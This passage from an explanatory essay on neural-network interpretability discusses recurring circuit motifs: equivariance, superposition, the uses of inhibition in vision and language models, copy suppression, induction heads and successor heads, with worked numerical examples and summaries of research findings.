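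Unioning over cases overlaps with equivariance. Olah and colleagues list the last step of the dog-head circuit again in their article on equivariance, as an equivariant-to-invariant circuit in which the weights flip. But not all circuits of that type form unions. The network also builds circle detectors from curve detectors, and a circle contains curves of every orientation at once, each in its own place. The circle detector therefore combines pieces of one object, while the dog-head detector responds to either of two alternatives. The two circuits have the same weight symmetry, but they differ in which inputs occur together in photographs and how strongly those inputs inhibit each other. Similarly, the wiring of a feedforward loop does not determine whether it computes AND or OR.

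### Is superposition a wiring pattern?

*Zoom In* gives an example of superposition in which the network first detects cars with a neuron that looks for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, then spreads the car feature over dog detectors. Olah and colleagues found this surprising and think that spreading the feature saves neurons for more important tasks.

A layer with only two neurons can represent three features by assigning each one a direction in the plane, 120° apart, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the two stored numbers by that feature's direction and adding the results. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, which recovers the feature exactly. If the first two are present together, both read 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement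 works well only if the features rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs. In n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, so large layers can represent many more features than they have neurons.

Olah and colleagues listed superposition as a motif because they had repeatedly seen this abstract pattern, but the essay's glossary leaves it out of its examples, which is easier to defend. Superposition is partly visible in the wiring, since one specialized neuron connects strongly to several neurons with other jobs, but many ordinary circuits have the same shape. Telling them apart requires knowing what the neurons respond to.

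Superposition also depends on the choice of nodes. If the nodes are features instead of neurons, the car feature is a single node again and the pattern disappears. Equivariance remains after this change, and Gorton's autoencoder features completed parts of the curve family. Superposition is better understood as a way of storing features in neurons than as a motif. It still matters for the study of motifs because it determines whether researchers can see the other patterns at the level of neurons.

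### Why would training produce symmetric weights?

A simple explanation is that these patterns reflect the orientations found in photographs. Curves and edges occur at every angle, so a filter that helps at one angle helps at the others. Whole objects appear in fewer orientations; a dog may face left or right but is seldom upside down. This fits the change from rotated families of filters in the early layers of InceptionV1 to mirrored pairs in the middle layers.

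The architecture determines which copies a network has to learn. A network without convolutions, trained on images, learns the same striped filters in its first layer at different positions, angles and sizes. Convolution builds in the copies at different positions, but the first layer of a convolutional network still learns copies that differ in angle, size and colour.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, January 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It proves that, under certain assumptions, if a network's overall function is exactly equivariant, then every layer must be equivariant too. An example of such a network is a classifier that gives the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image.

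The argument is easiest to follow for one hidden layer that computes

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and σ is the rule that each neuron applies to its sum. Let g mirror the image, and suppose f(g x) = f(x) for every image. Mirroring the image before applying W₁ is the same as leaving the image alone and using the mirrored weights W₁g. The networks with weights (W₁, W₂) and (W₁g, W₂) therefore compute the same function.

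The key assumption, identifiability, is that two sets of weights can compute the same function only if they are the same apart from a relabelling of the hidden neurons. For some choices of σ, the weights may also differ in sign or scale. It follows that W₁g = P W₁, where P reorders the neurons. Each row of W₁ is one neuron's filter, so mirroring all the filters gives back the same filters in a different order. Every filter must therefore be its own mirror image or have a mirrored partner in the layer, which is the family structure that researchers had found by inspection. The proof for deeper networks uses the same steps, after setting aside neurons that are inactive or duplicate one another.

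The theorem has several limits as an explanation of InceptionV1. Mathematicians have proved the identifiability assumption for networks with some smooth activation functions, such as tanh, but it is an open problem for deep networks with ReLU, which InceptionV1 uses. One obstacle is that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so a pair of neurons can pass a number through a layer unchanged. The theorem also does not cover networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and are standard in later networks. Finally, it does not determine which symmetry the hidden layers have, so either a layer of purely invariant filters or a layer of copies would satisfy it.

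The theorem's premise also fits mirroring better than rotation. A good classifier should still label a mirrored dog as a dog. But nothing in ImageNet training makes InceptionV1's outputs equivariant to rotations of 36°, so the theorem gives little reason to expect ten rotated curve detectors in an early layer. The symmetry of small patches of photographs remains the better explanation for the detectors.

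Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, with a penalty for any difference between the outputs for mirrored and unmirrored images. With tanh, most of the 64 first-layer filters were their own mirror images or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with the signs reversed, as the theorem predicts. By contrast, a network that used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and was trained to reproduce its input had many pairs in which one filter was the negative of the other, which let it use the bypass. These networks were explicitly trained to be symmetric, so the experiments show what form symmetry takes in a network that has it, but do not show that ordinary training would produce it.

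### Measuring learned equivariance

Inspecting features by hand cannot show how common equivariance is across a layer, or what increases it. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) measure equivariance with a score. They feed a network an image and a rotated copy, then rotate the response maps for the original image by the same angle. For each feature's map of the rotated image, they find the most strongly correlated of these maps. A high correlation with a different feature's map suggests that one feature is a rotated copy of the other, and a high correlation with the feature's own map means the feature is invariant to the rotation. A layer's score is the average of these correlations over its features.

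In a seven-layer convolutional network trained to read handwritten digits, rotation equivariance was much higher than invariance in the early and middle layers, so the network had learned rotated copies of filters more than symmetric filters. The experiment compared training on upright digits, on randomly rotated digits, and on rotated digits whose rotation the network also had to name. It left out 0, 1, 6 and 8, which look similar after some rotations. The results differed visibly between these conditions only in the last layers. This counts against the idea that a symmetric task produces equivariant circuits in early layers, but it is compatible with an explanation based on small patches, because even upright digits contain strokes at many angles.

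Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, raised the score for shifts of the image. Random cropping raised it in the middle and late layers, while mirroring had no clear effect. Narrower networks also scored higher than wider ones, which Bruintjes and colleagues take as a sign that equivariance arises from a need to compress. The score is biased towards wide layers, which offer more candidates for a good match by luck, so this bias cannot explain why narrower networks scored higher. Among six ImageNet models, those with higher translation equivariance in the early and middle layers tended to be more accurate, while rotation equivariance had little relation to accuracy. Six models are too few to be sure of this pattern, and the comparison does not show that equivariance caused the higher accuracy.

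*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) uses a different equivariance score, which measures how well a linear rule can recover the spatial layout of a layer's response to the original image from its response to a slightly shifted, scaled and rotated copy. The maximum score is 1. In an 18-layer convolutional network, equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose. Training on images altered in the same way raised equivariance in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to about 0.62, and invariance in the deepest layer from 0.28 to 0.41.

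The network may keep its families of copies even though the SEIS score falls with depth. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) shows that the score detects a response that moves across the image but misses one that moves between channels, which are the separate features at each position. When a curve rotates, the response moves between channels, from one rotated copy of the detector to another, so the score can count even a perfect family of copies as lost information.

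Schlesinger and colleagues also found that an established measure ranked an exactly equivariant network as the least equivariant of four and an untrained one as the most. Such measures rely on an assumption, made in advance, about how the hidden features should change. Their alternative compares two tables of how similar a layer's responses are for each pair of images, one for the original images and one for the rotated images. Reordering the neurons or rotating the whole space of responses leaves these similarities unchanged, so the tables must match if rotating the images changes the responses only in these ways. A mismatch therefore rules out exact equivariance of that kind, but a match does not prove it. A match also cannot distinguish equivariance from invariance, because invariant responses give matching tables too.

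They applied this test to the last layers of several kinds of network on six tasks, including image recognition, fluid flow and stress in materials. Training on rotated data raised the match on most tasks but not on colouring black-and-white photographs, perhaps because that task depends more on texture than on position. The improvement from augmentation is the most consistent result across the three studies, which used different scores, transformations and networks.

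### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and use attention heads to pass information between them, so they lack convolution's built-in symmetry. Bruintjes and colleagues compared six models and found that a vision transformer had less translation and rotation equivariance in its intermediate layers than the convolutional networks did. After the step that averages over positions, however, it had the most rotation equivariance of the six. Equivariance at the output is therefore a poor guide to the circuits inside a network.

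Lin and colleagues found that the equivariance score of a standard vision transformer rose from 0.44 to about 0.59 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.47 by the last layer. The score of ResNet-101, a convolutional network, fell from 0.94 to 0.51 across its layers. The transformer's score depends partly on its positional encoding, which marks where each patch lies. Removing the encoding lowered the average score across layers from 0.56 to 0.47, and scrambling it had about the same effect.

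Other recent tests mostly measure whether a transformer's features stay useful when the image is rotated. They usually study DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta trained without labels. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested a simple classifier that labels each part of an image from DINOv2's features. It scored 0.762 on upright images and 0.456 on images rotated by 90°, even though the researchers rotated the grid of features back before applying the classifier. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that the similarity between features for an image and its rotated copy falls as the angle grows in every model tested, most steeply in DINOv2. Both results show that the features are not invariant, but they don't count against equivariance. A network with a full set of rotated copies of its features would also respond to a rotated image with different neurons, and a classifier trained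 only on upright images would not have learned to use them.

*Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) tested whether a transformer's features keep track of rotation by trying to predict the angle between two versions of an image from the features of each. A large vision transformer trained with iBOT, a standard method that uses no labels, scored 0.238. When the training also required the network to reconstruct transformed images, the score rose to 0.937. As with data augmentation in convolutional networks, what training rewards strongly affects how much of the symmetry the network represents.

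These tests measure information in a whole layer. They do not look for the motif itself, which consists of transformed units with symmetric weights between them. The nearest example in attention comes from Shahverdi and colleagues, who trained a small network with an attention layer of eight heads to reproduce CIFAR-10 images. When they mirrored an image, most heads' attention patterns were roughly mirrored too, and two of the heads also swapped roles, as a mirrored pair of dog-head detectors would. This network was also trained with a penalty for asymmetry, and they present the example as an illustration.

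## Is inhibition used in the same ways across circuits?

Many of the vision circuits described so far, including those for curves and dog heads, depend on negative weights. In trained networks, negative influence has at least four uses. It makes a detector more specific, decides between alternatives, overrides a default response, and holds back an answer the network already favours. Whether inhibition counts as one motif depends on whether these uses share a pattern of connections as well as a negative sign.

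### Subtracting the cases to ignore

Gabriel Goh's motif uses negative weights to make a unit more specialized. The unit's positive inputs are too broad, so negative weights from other units suppress its response to cases it should ignore. For example, InceptionV1's car detector responds to windows above wheels, and *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) points out that the same features inhibit it when their positions are reversed.

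Suppose all four weights have a size of 1. An upright car gives the detector 1 + 1 = 2. A jumble with wheels and windows everywhere gives 2 − 2 = 0. With only the positive weights, the jumble would also score 2, and the detector could not distinguish it from a car.

Olah and colleagues show that the units that detect a person beside an animal have similar wiring. Human detectors excite these units on the side where the person should be and inhibit them on the other side. Other units, mainly dog detectors, do the reverse.

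Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, argue that researchers neglect inhibition. Negative weights make up about half of the learned weights in a typical deep network, yet the usual explanations list only positive parts, such as a rabbit detector built from detectors for legs, ears and eyes. Inhibition also works differently from excitation, because with ReLU a negative weight has an effect only when something else is exciting the unit. The image that pushes the car detector's sum furthest below zero might contain only misplaced wheels, and the detector would not have responded to those anyway. Near misses, which contain some of the right parts, reveal more about what the negative weights do.

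Hamblin and colleagues tested their account by disabling inhibitory connections ("virtual lesioning") and report that the results support it. Their conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much of a typical feature's selectivity depends on inhibition.

In a small enough network, we can follow the subtraction exactly. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) examines a network that learned to decide whether a logical formula is true. Suppose the formula is "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)". A neuron that adds all four inputs gets 2 when only x₁ and x₂ are on, which makes the formula true, but also when only x₁ and x₃ are on, which makes it false. A second neuron with weights +1, −1, +1 and −1 gets 0 in the true case and 2 in the false one, so subtracting its output leaves 2 and 0. Three more neurons with the signs arranged differently cancel the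 sum for the other false pairs.

In all four subtracting neurons, the two inputs of one clause have opposite weights. The trained network also tended strongly toward this arrangement. The paper calls such neurons negative witnesses because they provide evidence that the formula is false.

### Competition between alternatives

In specialization, one unit benefits from the subtraction. In competition, two units each subtract the evidence for the other. Suppose the evidence for A is 1.0 and the evidence for B is 0.8, and each unit in the next layer takes its own evidence minus half of its rival's:

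| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial evidence | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| After one layer | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| After two layers | 0.45 | 0 |

A's response starts 25% larger than B's. It is twice as large after one layer, and B is silent after two. By then A has also lost more than half of its original response. If the strength of the inhibition is w, each layer multiplies the gap between the two responses by 1 + w and their total by 1 − w. When w is 0.5, the gap as a share of the total therefore triples with each layer.

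InceptionV1's colour units compete over several layers, and the targets of the inhibition change with depth. Olah and colleagues found that very different hues inhibit one another in early layers. Later layers receive hues that are already well separated, so inhibition falls mainly on similar hues, and the weights between distant hues are close to zero. The competition seems to concentrate on hues that the network could still confuse. This evidence comes from reading the weights of units chosen for their clean wiring.

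In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and their estimated influence on each other and on the output. The features come from a second model trained to imitate Claude, so the group checked its conclusions by changing the activity of features inside Claude itself.

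One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked Claude which one other symptom to ask about. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, were the most prominent, but features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were also active. Claude's most likely answer was visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. When researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile-duct disorders.

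This shows that the rival could take over, but not that the two groups of features inhibit each other. In its last step, a language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises *e* to each score and divides by the total. With only two possible words, scores of 3 and 2 become 73% and 27%. If the first score falls to 1, the probabilities become 27% and 73%, even though the second word's score and the weights leading to it have not changed. Alternatives can therefore compete through the shared total without any negative connection between them.

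### A default that evidence overrides

Language models sometimes make up answers, and companies train them further to say when they don't know. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the fragment "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of features they labelled "can't answer". Features that are active in almost any user-assistant conversation excite this group directly, so Claude's default is to decline. Features for unfamiliar names excite the group further. A general feature for first names activates these unfamiliar-name features, so names also count as unfamiliar by default.

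Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Claude replies "Basketball". To test the circuit, the group switched its parts on and off:

| Question | Change | Claude's response |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate the known-answer and known-entity features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
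| Jordan's sport | Inhibit the known-answer features | Sometimes a word that suggests uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate the unfamiliar-name features | No refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers | Activate the known-answer features | Makes up an answer instead of admitting ignorance |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher | Strongly inhibit the known-answer and known-entity features | Declines to answer |

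The circuit failed without any intervention when Claude was asked about Karpathy and credited him with a famous paper he did not write. His name had weakly activated some of the same features as Jordan's, and these inhibited the "can't answer" group even though Claude did not know the answer. The features seem to respond to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether Claude knows the particular fact.

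The failed intervention in the third row does not by itself contradict the circuit. If the default contributes 1 to the "can't answer" features, an unfamiliar name another 1, and a known answer −3, then Batkin's name gives 2 and Jordan's gives 1 − 3 = −2. Activating the unfamiliar-name features for Jordan raises the sum only to −1, so the "can't answer" features stay off. But Lindsey and colleagues also had to change features by amounts that were large compared with their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that the features and connections they identified are only part of the mechanism.

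The method also guarantees some of the predicted effects on intermediate features, so the changes in Claude's words are better evidence than the changes in the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples from the roughly one in four prompts for which their graphs gave satisfying insight. The default circuit is therefore well supported in Claude 3.5 Haiku for questions like these but less certain elsewhere.

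InceptionV1 has a much simpler circuit of the same kind. Its black-and-white detectors have almost no large positive weights, only negative ones from colour detectors. Negative inputs cannot activate a unit, so something else must supply a steady positive input, such as the constant that networks usually add to each neuron's sum. The unit then responds unless colour switches it off. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit in the next layer that detects black and white at the centre of its patch. Its five strongest inputs are all positive and come from detectors that compare black and white with colour. Tracing the weights one layer further back shows that together these inputs detect an absence of colour.

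### Holding back the favourite

Some components lower the score of the answer that the rest of the network is promoting. Kevin Wang and colleagues found two of them in 2022 while tracing the circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names, which Merullo and colleagues later found again in GPT2-Medium. Several attention heads raise the score of the correct name, while two others, called negative name movers, lower it. Removing these two heads' direct influence on the output widened the correct name's lead. Wang and colleagues suggested that the heads hedge the model's predictions, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

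This is plausible because training penalizes overconfidence. For each word, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose there are two possible next words, and the model gives its top-ranked word a probability of 99% when that word is right only 90% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.47. If it lowers that probability to 90%, the penalty falls to 0.33. A component that reduces the top-ranked word's score by the right amount therefore improves the model, even though it always lowers the score of the most likely answer.

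In 2023 Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and colleagues studied one of the two heads across ordinary text and found that it had a more general function, which they called copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour repeating "love", and the head lowers its score, making words such as "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, what remained explained 76.9% of the head's effect. This test was unusually thorough, since most interventions test a component on only one task.

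Their account also helps explain why other parts of a network often make up some of the loss when researchers disable a head that copies names. The copying head's strong prediction triggers suppression, so disabling the head leaves less to suppress. In one narrow task, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of this compensation to copy suppression. Researchers who disable a head to judge its importance can therefore underestimate how much the head matters.

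Claude 3.5 Haiku has features with a similar effect. Lindsey and colleagues often saw features in late layers that become active just before a particular word and have strong negative weights to that word. One made "Austin" less likely when Claude was about to name the capital of Texas. The group suspects that such features regulate confidence, but is unsure exactly what they do, why there are so many, and why they are prominent only in late layers. At least part of the reason they appear late is that a network can suppress its leading candidate only after it has computed one.

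The feature that lowered "rabbit" at the end of a line of verse also raised "ra" and "bit". This fits the confidence explanation less well, because reducing confidence in the word would not require raising its fragments. Language models write in pieces of text called tokens, and a word can often be written as one token or several, so the feature might partly be moving probability between ways of writing the same word.

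Models can also lower confidence without targeting a particular word. In 2024 Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues explained how a small set of "entropy neurons" does this in models of up to seven billion parameters. Just before computing its scores, a language model divides its activity by a measure of the activity's overall size. Entropy neurons add activity in directions that barely affect the scores directly, which increases the divisor and shrinks all the scores together. If two candidate words have scores of 3 and 2, halving both lowers the favoured word's probability from 73% to 62%. This mechanism cannot explain the features that Lindsey and colleagues describe, which act on one word at a time, but it shows that a model can lower confidence without a negative weight to the favoured answer.

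### Inhibition in brains

Most neurons in a brain either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, but an artificial neuron can excite some and inhibit others. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) separated the positive and negative contributions that each channel made to the output of ResNet-50, an image network. In early layers, the sizes of a channel's positive and negative contributions were highly correlated, so a channel that strongly supported an answer in some places usually counted strongly against it in others. This correlation weakened in later layers.

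In a brain, an excitatory neuron can suppress a rival only through an inhibitory neuron. *Neural Models of Task Adaptation* (2025) uses a common version of this arrangement in a simulated network of spiking neurons. Each excitatory neuron activates an inhibitory partner, which suppresses every other excitatory neuron. Only the most strongly activated neurons stay on, an outcome known as winner-take-all. Ten competing neurons need ten connections to their partners and 90 inhibitory connections back.

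Here the inhibition runs in a loop, whereas InceptionV1 passes signals only forwards, and this changes the result even when the strengths are the same. Suppose the evidence is again 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, now with inhibition at 0.8. In a single forward step, A gets 1.0 − 0.64 = 0.36 and B gets 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. In a loop that settles, B also drops to 0, but it then stops inhibiting A, so A returns to 1.0. The loop can pick a winner without lowering the winner's final value, which a forward circuit cannot do because it subtracts the rival's original evidence.

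The best-known example of competition in the nervous system is lateral inhibition, in which active cells suppress their neighbours. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes it in the retina, where horizontal cells pool signals from surrounding light-sensitive cells and inhibit those near the centre, which makes local differences stand out. InceptionV1's later hue circuits resemble it most closely, since each unit inhibits its near neighbours on the colour wheel but not distant hues. The paper notes that selectivity in the cortex can come from the pattern of incoming excitation and from a neuron's firing threshold, as well as from inhibition. InceptionV1 also combines selective excitation with a threshold, so selectivity alone does not prove inhibition in either system.

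Brains can also divide. In the 1990s David Heeger proposed that a neuron in the visual cortex divides its input by the pooled activity of its neighbours:

response = x / (σ + sum of all x)

Divisive normalization divides each neuron's input by the sum of all the inputs plus a constant, σ. If σ is 5, two neurons with inputs of 10 and 5 respond at 0.5 and 0.25. Doubling both inputs raises the responses only to 0.57 and 0.29, so the operation limits their overall size while keeping the two-to-one ratio. Subtracting the same amount from both neurons would change the ratio, which is why subtraction suits sharpening a contrast. Softmax and the entropy neurons are examples of division, while the car detector and the hue circuits use subtraction.

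A simulation links inhibition in brains more directly to specialization. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) trained ten model neurons, one per digit, to recognize the ten digits. Each neuron had branching inputs and separate excitatory and inhibitory contacts. With training, excitatory contacts came to sample more of the pixels that are active in a neuron's own digit, and inhibitory contacts came to sample fewer of them. In a larger version, some of the strongest inhibition fell on pixels that are dark in the neuron's own digit but active in others. Training found the same use for inhibition under a constraint that artificial neurons do not normally have, but the simulation does not show that real neurons learn the same way.

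### A shared wiring pattern, or only a sign?

The four uses can be compared by asking what excites the target, what inhibits it, and whether the two sources are connected.

| Use | Source of excitation | Source of inhibition | Link between the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialization | A broad detector | A detector of the cases to ignore | None needed |
| Competition | Evidence for the unit's own alternative | Evidence for the rival | Each source also acts on the other's target, with the signs swapped |
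| Default and override | A feature active in nearly every case | Evidence against the default | None needed |
| Holding back the favourite | The components that predict the answer | A head or feature that the prediction activates | Excitation drives inhibition |

Specialization and default circuits have the same wiring. The black-and-white detector could go in either row, because it can be described as a unit that detects everything and subtracts colour. The two kinds of circuit differ in how often the source of excitation is active, which affects what happens when researchers remove the inhibition. A car detector without its negative weights would respond to more jumbles, while a "can't answer" group without its negative inputs would respond to almost every question.

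In competition, two specialized units share their inputs. They are wired as a bi-fan, like the one in the *E. coli* network, with each input exciting one unit and inhibiting the other. Copy suppression is wired differently again. The prediction of a word raises that word's score directly and also activates the attention head that lowers it, which forms an incoherent feedforward loop.

Specialization and defaults share the same wiring, one positive and one negative input to the same unit, which is too simple to identify either one. If about half of all weights are negative and the signs fall at random, a unit with only ten inputs has both kinds 99.8% of the time, and real units have hundreds of inputs. The pattern would not look unusual against any null model that kept the share of negative weights, although the specialization it supports may be essential to the network.

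Even the sign of a connection depends on which units count as nodes. InceptionV1's boundary detectors respond to a change between fine and smooth texture in either direction. They add the outputs of two units, one that detects fine texture on the left and one that detects it on the right. Fine texture on the left excites the first unit with a weight of, say, +1 and inhibits the second with −1. ReLU sets the second unit's output to zero, so the boundary detector receives 1 from the first. But multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives zero, as if fine texture on the left had no influence. Voss and colleagues use this example to warn that weights multiplied across layers can mislead. A graph that records only the net effect between distant units would leave out this connection.

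Crossed inhibition and copy suppression are better candidates for motifs, because their wiring is specific enough to count and compare with a null model. The null model would have to keep the proportion of negative weights. The count would also have to treat rotated copies of one circuit as a single instance, because otherwise the ten curve detectors alone would add dozens of crossed pairs.

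## Which patterns recur in language models, and how far do they carry over?

Most patterns that researchers have found repeatedly in language models depend on attention heads. In copy suppression, a head attends to an earlier appearance of a word and lowers that word's score. The best-studied pattern is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Induction heads occur in models of many sizes, but that alone does not make them a motif.

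### Attention heads and the residual stream

For every token in a text, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as a representation of the token alone. Each attention head and MLP block reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so any later component can read what any earlier one added. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into scores for the next token.

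A head moves information between positions. From the stream at each position it computes three shorter lists, the query, the key and the value. To update position i, the head multiplies the query at i by the key at each position j up to i, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a match score. Softmax turns the match scores into weights a(i, j) that add up to one. The head then adds to the stream at i

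sum over j of a(i, j) × value(j)

If one position has a match score of 4 and three others have 0, the first gets 95% of the weight, and the head's output is almost a copy of that position's value. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head copies from, and the values determine what it copies.

### The induction head

When a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a previous-token head in an early layer copies information from each token to the next, so the residual stream at "sat" records that "cat" came before. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from these records and its queries from the current token, so the query at the second "cat" matches the key at "sat". The value there represents "sat" itself, so the head raises the score of "sat" as the next word. Whenever a text contains A B and later A again, the two heads together raise the score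 of B, whatever tokens A and B are.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour because the weights are hard to analyse directly in large models. They gave models a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. To count as an induction head, a head had to attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and raise that token's score. Because the tokens were random, the model could not have memorized the sequence.

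The group followed 34 models through training and also measured in-context learning, a model's tendency to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Their score was the difference in loss, the training penalty per token, between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with at least two layers, the difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period as this rise. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

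The models' mistakes changed as the mechanism predicts. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at finishing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always come before "Dursley" until then.

Two interventions support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. One-layer models never formed induction heads, because a key in the first layer can depend only on its own token. Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each key could also include the key of the preceding position, which provides the information that a previous-token head normally supplies. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. They also disabled heads in trained models. In small models without MLP blocks, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

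The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had no such disabling experiments for their full-scale models. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training, so two changes could easily seem to coincide. They point out that a third change might have caused both. For example, the models may have learned at that moment to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

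In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads in 12 language models with function vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. A model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many function vector heads started as induction heads earlier in training. These results don't flatly contradict those of Olsson and colleagues, who measured the fall in loss over a long text, not success on tasks given by example. But in large models, induction heads now look more like a stage in developing the ability to learn tasks from examples than the main mechanism for it.

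The 2022 results are good evidence of universality, at least in behaviour, but they don't meet Olah and colleagues' standard for circuits, which requires the same structure of weights in each model. The evidence for a motif is less clear. In 2024 Aaditya Singh and colleagues found that small models trained on artificial data form several induction heads, whose effects add up, but these are copies of one circuit doing the same job. Finding the same two-step arrangement doing a different job with different parts would be better evidence of a motif.

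### Successor heads

A successor head raises the score of the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "2" after "1". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) searched for such heads by passing a token through only the model's first MLP block and a single head. A head passes for "Monday" if it raises the score of "Tuesday" more than that of any other day. It counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in eight series, which include numerals, number words, days, months and letters. The researchers found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

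The threshold is fairly lenient. The numerals from 1 to 200 make up about two thirds of the tokens, so a head could pass without handling days or months at all. Evidence from inside the models partly makes up for this. In a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, some sparse autoencoder features correspond to the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32" and "172", and also on "February", "second" and "twelve". A simple classifier trained only on numerals to predict the last digit was right for 94 of 102 tokens from the other series. The head therefore seems to use an item's position in its series much more than the type of series. The features match last digits imperfectly, since on average only 58.5% of the numerals with a given last digit shared the same most important feature.

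Gould and colleagues describe their finding as a weak form of universality, which fits the evidence. It is also a case of component reuse, because one head handles days, months and numerals. It does not show a motif, because the recurring part is a single head rather than an arrangement of different parts.

### What a shared component proves

Merullo and colleagues compared GPT2-Medium's circuits for the name task and the colour task. The circuits contain 29 and 28 of the model's 384 attention heads and have 25 in common. Two random selections of those sizes would share about two.

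Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the shared heads do the same thing in both tasks. GPT2-Medium named the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Its answer was always one of the three colours in the question, so guessing would give 33%. The heads that inhibit attention to the repeated name in the name task were also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads that copy the answer responded as the name circuit predicts. The adjustment was meant to test the circuit, not to serve as a practical repair. The result is better evidence of a shared method than the overlap in heads, because it shows that the copying heads respond to the same signal in both tasks.

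Li and Subramani tested how widely such conclusions hold. They used two automatic methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate each node's contribution to an answer without disabling nodes one at a time. Their five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each before and after training to follow instructions, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

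For each of 1,000 prompts per task, researchers selected the 10% of nodes that contributed most. A task's circuit consists of the nodes in at least half of these selections. Consistency is the share of each prompt's selection that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the extra accuracy a task loses when researchers disable its own circuit instead of another task's.

| Nodes | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP | Specificity, EAP-IG | Specificity, RelP |
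|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are therefore consistent but hardly specific, and circuits of neurons are the reverse. The consistency figures are medians over the models and tasks. If a component has to appear for every prompt, consistency is lower, averaging 38.5% under EAP-IG.

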